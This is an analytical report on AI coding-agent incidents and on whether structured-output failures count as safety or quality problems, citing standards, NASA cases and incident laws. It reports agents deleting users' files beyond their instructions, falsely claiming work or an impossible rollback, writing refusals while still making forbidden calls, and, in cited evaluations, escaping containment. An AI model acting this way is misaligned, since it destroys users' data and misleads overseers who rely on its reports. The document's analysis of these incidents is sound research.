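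### Misread results and missing actions

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had destroyed his files while reorganizing them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent still tried to move the files into that folder one by one. When the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows treats its name as a new name for the file, so each file replaced the one before it, and only the last survived.

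In STPA's terms, this is an action in the wrong order, because the moves were safe only after the folder existed. Each move was a valid command, so checking the commands one at a time would have found nothing wrong. A harness could have prevented the loss by stopping after the failed command, or by checking that the folder existed before the first move.

The Claude Code deletion in September 2026 involved a similar false assumption about folders. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer had told the agent to test some corrections on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven tasks went well. In the last, the test area contained 614 links to folders elsewhere on the computer, and the agent followed them when it cleaned up. It deleted about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 belonged to the developer's working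 system. The agent also destroyed the saved history he would have needed to restore them. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

Reports of missing actions are harder to find. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user describes an agent that claimed in May to have written several new files that passed their tests. None of the files existed on disk. The user noticed and reported no loss beyond the wasted work. But the files were part of a security feature, and a developer who believed the agent could have released a product without that feature.

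A backup outside an agent's reach can keep a deletion from becoming a permanent loss. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes after he asked it to renumber some pages. He recovered them because Dropbox kept older versions that the agent couldn't reach. By contrast, a television show could not air after an agent with access to the production's server wiped the finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

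### What incident reports can show

These cases show that a single bad command from an agent can destroy valuable data. The evidence about causes is weaker, because much of it comes from the agents themselves. When an agent explains a mistake, it generates a likely explanation from the text of the session, as it would generate any other text. In a second Hacker News discussion, some commenters thought these explanations useful because an agent can search a long session faster than a person can. Others replied that an agent will just as readily explain an action it never took.

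Some of these explanations were wrong. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes his later message that the rollback had worked. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent said. The Gemini agent told Gupta that his files had gone to "an unknown location", but most of them no longer existed. An agent's account of which command it ran is more useful than its account of why, because someone with the logs can check it.

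Users' accounts of an incident can also change. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user first wrote that the agent had destroyed decades of unrecoverable files without asking for confirmation. Later in the thread, the same user reported recovering most of the files from the cloud and said the tool had asked for permission so often that approving became a habit.

Incident databases add little independent evidence. The entry for Tassos's drive is based on two press articles about his account. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) has an AI-written summary that calls the loss irreversible and does not mention his backups. Entries in two databases can therefore look like separate confirmation when both go back to one Reddit post.

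None of these reports gives a rate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security software for AI agents, and calculating a rate would require the total number of agent sessions. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million sessions, or one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. OpenAI described the Codex deletions as happening "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), and gave no figure.

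The reports are also unrepresentative in the kinds of harm they cover. Nearly all describe deleted or overwritten files, which an owner tends to notice within hours, and none describes an injury. A wrong figure in an invoice or a wrong unit in a medical record leaves the system running normally, and someone who finds the error months later may have no reason to suspect an agent. Incident reports therefore provide very little evidence of how often valid-but-wrong records do harm.

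The companies that make agents could estimate some of these rates from their own records, if the records are complete. Cursor keeps a list of files its agent has deleted, but the list covers only files deleted with one tool in certain projects. It does not include the command that wiped the user's C: drive in June.

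## Software quality or AI safety: the arguments for each classification

Whether a failure like the PocketOS deletion is a safety problem depends partly on what happened and partly on what "safety" means. The classification can determine who tests a system, what delays a release and which failures a company has to report.

### What the words mean

Dulac, Marais and Leveson point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that a worker who breaks the rules to prevent an accident is unreliable but safe, because reliability means meeting a specification. A language model can also be unreliable but safe. If a hospital's program expects a medication order and the model declines in plain English to write a fatal one, its response breaks the format but is safer for the patient.

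Safety has several competing definitions. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) cites the industrial standard IEC 61508, which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or of damage to people's health, property or the environment. The paper reports that the term has "fractured" as AI has spread into ordinary software. Some researchers now use it for any direct technical harm, including bias and misinformation, while others use it for existential risks. Product guidelines are also getting broader. UL 3115, published in 2026, covers cars and medical devices, but also purely digital products such as customer service chatbots.

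The levothyroxine order written in milligrams is a safety problem under the industrial definition, but a meeting booked for the wrong Thursday is not. The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify because it depends on whether a company's data count as property. Someone who uses "AI safety" only for existential risks would not count any of the three as an AI safety problem.

### Safety as a part of quality

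To call these failures safety problems rather than quality problems is to assume that they can't be both. The main international standard for software quality contradicts this. In the 2023 edition of the standard, ISO/IEC 25010, ISO/IEC (2023) added safety to the characteristics that make up a product's quality. According to *ISO 25010*, a web page that summarizes the standard, safety is the degree to which a product avoids endangering human life, health, property or the environment. It has five parts, and each applies to software that acts on a model's output:

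| Part of safety | What the product does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational constraint | Stays within safe limits when it meets a hazard | Rejects a dose above the drug's maximum, whatever the unit |
| Risk identification | Detects events that could cause unacceptable damage | Recognizes that a deletion command targets a whole drive |
| Fail safe | Returns to a safe state after a failure | Blocks a payment when the safety check's verdict doesn't parse |
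| Hazard warning | Warns people or controls in time to react | Alerts a nurse when the command to stop a pump is malformed |
| Safe integration | Stays safe when combined with other components | Still catches bad calls after a change of model |

By this standard, a harness that drops a malformed stop command without telling anyone has a quality defect and a safety defect at once.

A standards committee can decide how engineers use a word, but that doesn't determine whether a particular failure does harm. Leveson also objects to judging a product's safety apart from the system around it. An article in Communications of the ACM describes guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. The standard partly meets this objection by including safe integration, but a company that sells access to a model can't know every tool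 its customers will connect to it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put safety inside reliability instead. They divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and use "safety" only for how much harm an agent's failures do. Changes of format come under robustness, where the tests include reordering JSON fields and renaming a tool's parameters. They calculate safety as

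safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where a violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They then leave this score out of the overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average.

The safety score can hide the same problem. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent that commits high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. A developer therefore needs to see frequency and severity separately, and Rabanser and colleagues report both.

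### The Mars Climate Orbiter

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to an interface error that was plainly a software defect. The spacecraft fired small thrusters from time to time to remove the momentum that built up in its flywheels. Ground software calculated the effect of each firing and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that a written specification set the format of this file and its units, newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote the values in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by that factor. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the small errors added up over nine months. The navigators had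 aimed to pass 226 km above Mars. The spacecraft could have survived an altitude as low as 80 km, but later calculations put it at 57 km.

The file's earlier faults were more obvious. For four months, format errors and incorrect specifications for the spacecraft's orientation made it unusable, so the navigators relied on emails from the contractor. They began to receive correctly formatted files in April 1999, and within a week they could see that something was wrong with the figures. Engineers had fixed the format, but the file still contained wrong values that triggered no error. A developer who turns on schema enforcement might be left with the same problem. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson criticizes the project for continuing to rely on the "supposedly fixed" software without manual checks or alternative calculations.

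A schema that required a number would have accepted the figure in either unit. A field for the unit might not have helped, since the software could have written "newton-seconds" beside a value in pound-seconds. A better check was available, because the spacecraft made its own calculation of each change in velocity, in metric units, and sent the result to Earth. The navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. The investigators thought comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

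NASA has treated the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter as a failure of both software testing and safety. The investigators called the wrong units the root cause and listed inadequate verification among eight contributing causes. NASA later used the case in safety training in *Lost In Translation* (2009), which quotes Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory as saying that the real problem was the failure to check the system from end to end and find the error.

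The case is also hard to reconcile with Leveson's claim, in Communications of the ACM, that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirement for this file was correct, and the software violated it. Leveson could reply that the project's wider requirements were incomplete, for example on what to do when navigation data conflicted. Even so, an ordinary test of the software against its specification could have saved the spacecraft, which supports the view that such failures are a matter of quality.

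### Arguments for treating the failures as safety problems

Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety provides one argument:

1. A loss can occur when every component meets its specification, and a component can break its specification without causing a loss.
2. Therefore, making a model's output more reliable doesn't by itself make the system safe, and somebody has to analyze the possible losses separately.

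In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson states the general rule that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost a few months after the Orbiter, is an example. Its landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software most likely took this signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The legs behaved as engineers knew they would, and the software's requirements didn't mention the false signal. Similarly, a model can write a valid call and a harness can execute it as designed, with a disastrous result.

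The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that format errors are safety problems. If reliability and safety are separate, a malformed call is not a hazard merely because it is malformed, and Leveson makes the same point about component failures in general. Most malformed calls end in a retry. The argument is a good reason for a hospital to study how its infusion pump could hurt someone, but the hospital may or may not find that a format error, such as a missing brace, could be a cause.

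A different argument starts from the harm that broken systems already do. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, object that debates about AI tend to assume the systems work. They collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly did harm. In one, Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused people of unemployment benefit fraud in more than 20,000 cases. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The argument runs as follows:

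1. AI systems that don't work have seriously harmed people.
2. A field that aims to prevent harm from AI should deal with the main sources of that harm.
3. Therefore, AI safety should include systems that don't work.

Raji and colleagues sort the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and false claims about what a product can do. Most structured output failures would count as engineering failures or failures after deployment. Engineering failures include missing safety features, as in a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could turn off by waving. The detector sometimes mistook other movements for a wave and had no safeguard against shutting off by accident. A harness that fills in a default dose when the model leaves one out would have much the same flaw.

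This evidence supports the first premise well, but Raji and colleagues don't draw the conclusion in quite this form. Many of the remedies they discuss come from consumer protection law, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. They also call fears of losing control of very intelligent agents "extremely premature", because those fears assume that the systems work. That criticism is now out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite cyber evaluations in which agents got past their containment or used available network access to affect real systems. Agents this capable can still make simple formatting errors, such as misplacing a quotation mark.

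The remaining argument concerns testing:

1. Ordinary quality tests check whether a product does its intended job with the inputs its developers expect.
2. Some structured output failures appear only with harmful requests, or when a safety check itself returns something unreadable.
3. Therefore, ordinary quality tests will miss them.

A defender of the quality view can answer that this describes poor testing, since competent testers check values as well as formats and include rare conditions. This is a good answer for wrong dates and invented addresses, which a tester can find by comparing the output with the request. It is weaker for refusals, because a tester working from the calendar tool's specification has no reason to ask the assistant to harass somebody. A model that refuses in words but still makes the tool call would therefore pass. To find that failure, someone has to choose a harmful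 act and test whether the system would carry it out.

### Arguments for treating the failures as software quality

The commercial argument for the quality view is simple:

1. Safety researchers and regulators should concentrate on problems that companies have little reason to fix.
2. Format errors drive away paying customers, so companies have a strong reason to fix them.
3. Therefore, safety researchers and regulators can leave format errors to the companies.

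The market for structured output supports the second premise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer schema enforcement, and OpenRouter sends traffic away from providers whose tool calls fail. But customers can only complain about errors they notice, and they may not notice a wrong value in a valid record for months. A customer may also prefer a safety check that fails open, because it keeps the service running.

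The person harmed may not be the customer. Michigan's government used MiDAS, but Brian Russell was the one who went bankrupt. Dana is in a similar position on a much smaller scale, since she receives the calendar assistant's mistaken invitations and has no contract with anyone who could prevent them.

Another argument is that stronger models make the problem go away. Recent commercial models lose little accuracy when they have to follow a format. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Most models coped well when the researchers injected tool faults or changed the names and formats in the tools' data, and the newest models broke the rules of a customer service test much less often than older ones.

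Overall reliability, however, rose only slightly in two years, while accuracy improved much more. Models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed it on another, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common rule violation in the customer service test, which used only 26 tasks. The argument is therefore much stronger for the form of a call than for its content. Greater use could also outweigh the improvement. If the failure rate per call halves while the number of calls grows tenfold, there are five times as many failures.

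Pan and colleagues make the case that engineers already have most of the methods they need. They adapt established reliability engineering to AI, including accelerated testing, monitoring in use and a formal loop for reporting and correcting failures. Their framework has four levels, and they list "schema breakage" at the lowest, next to slow responses and wrong predictions:

| Level | Examples from structured output |
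|---|---|
| Technical component | A call that breaks the schema |
| Operational loop | Endless retries, or a skipped validation step |
| Agent's conduct | A forbidden call that comes with a written refusal |
| Network and governance | Several agents that pass on the same wrong record |

Only the first row contains what most people would call a format error. Pan and colleagues point out that a severe incident can involve several levels at once, so a team that fixes the schema may have solved only part of the problem.

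One of their main tools is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail, then the causes, the effects and the available controls. Leveson considers FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis because it starts from failed components. Pan and colleagues seem to recognize this problem. They describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a model presents it as current and a technician follows it, though no part appears to have failed. Their version of FMEA covers people, tools and governance as well as components. Known methods are therefore a good start, but Pan and colleagues, who advocate them, still conclude that new measurements and safety guardrails are "urgently needed".

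The last argument for the quality view concerns attention:

1. The money and effort available for AI safety are limited.
2. If every defect counts as a safety problem, companies can present ordinary product improvements as progress on safety.
3. Safety problems that better products don't solve will then receive less attention.
4. Therefore, "AI safety" should not include ordinary defects.

Ren and colleagues named this worry in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general capability tests, and found that many safety scores mostly rose with capability. They proposed focusing safety research on goals that can be separated from general progress in AI. Format compliance is an obvious candidate for safetywashing, since a company could halve its malformed calls by training a more capable model and then announce that the model was safer.

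The worry is reasonable, but the proposed test sorts problems by whether general progress will solve them, not by how much harm they do. In the results from Rabanser and colleagues, more capable models violated customer service rules less often, so by this test the violations might not belong in safety research, even though they include unauthorized changes to people's bookings. Consistency improved little with capability, so inconsistency might qualify, even when an agent only takes a different route to the same answer. The test is useful for deciding where to spend research money, but much less useful for a hospital that has to decide whether its current system is safe. It is also possible to count some of these failures as safety problems without counting every stray code fence.

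### What the label changes in practice

The label given to a problem can have serious consequences, as the 1994 crash of a China Airlines A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people, shows. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, earlier incidents had led to a modification of the aircraft's flight control computers. The modification was "recommended" and not "mandatory" because nobody had officially called the computer problem a cause of those incidents. Before the crash, the airline had decided to wait until the computers next needed repair to make the modification.

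For an agent that writes structured output, the label could affect at least these decisions:

| Decision | If the failure is a quality defect | If the failure is a safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests for it | The product team, working from the specification | Also people outside the team, working from possible losses |
| What blocks a release | An error rate above the target | A plausible route to a serious loss, even a rare one |
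| What gets reported | An entry in the bug tracker | An incident that managers, and sometimes regulators, must review |

The reporting row matters because where people report a problem can affect whether it gets fixed. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators noticed the conflicting data months before the loss, but they discussed it by email and never entered it in the project's formal system for anomalies. The investigators found that this helped the problem slip "through the cracks".

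Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an organization moves an agent from a pilot into normal use, with stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. Under this approach, the same malformed call could be a minor defect in one product and block the release of another.

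Classifying structured output failures as a safety or quality problem changes little unless developers have procedures for handling them. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who build software on existing AI models and surveyed 86. Most were well aware that AI components can fail, yet they often did too little about it when preparing a project or choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of concrete guidance. If the failures are classified as safety problems, reviewers who must examine every missing bracket also have less time for commands that could delete a database.

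### What the law would count as an incident

Two US states and the European Union have written their own definitions of an AI incident. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that develop frontier models, which a committee of the California State Assembly describes as the most powerful and expensive ones. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

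- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

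New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that the final version adopts some of California's key definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

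The EU AI Act covers a wider range of consequences. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It requires reports of these incidents from providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, and from developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk.

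Applied to failures in structured output, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Failure | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting on the wrong Thursday | No | No |
| The PocketOS deletion | No, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small | Doubtful, since a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system |
| A patient injured by a dose in the wrong unit | Only if a wrong unit counts as loss of control | Yes, if the hospital's system is high-risk |
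| A wrong value that cuts off someone's benefits | No | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights |
| A written refusal with a forbidden call | Very unlikely, since the model would have to be deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the call exposes private data |

None of these laws makes reporting depend on whether the output was malformed. The same wrong unit could be reportable in Europe if it injures a patient, but not reportable anywhere if a pharmacist catches it. Such near misses are often the best warning a hospital will get, so the hospital and its suppliers would need to record them even when the law does not require it.
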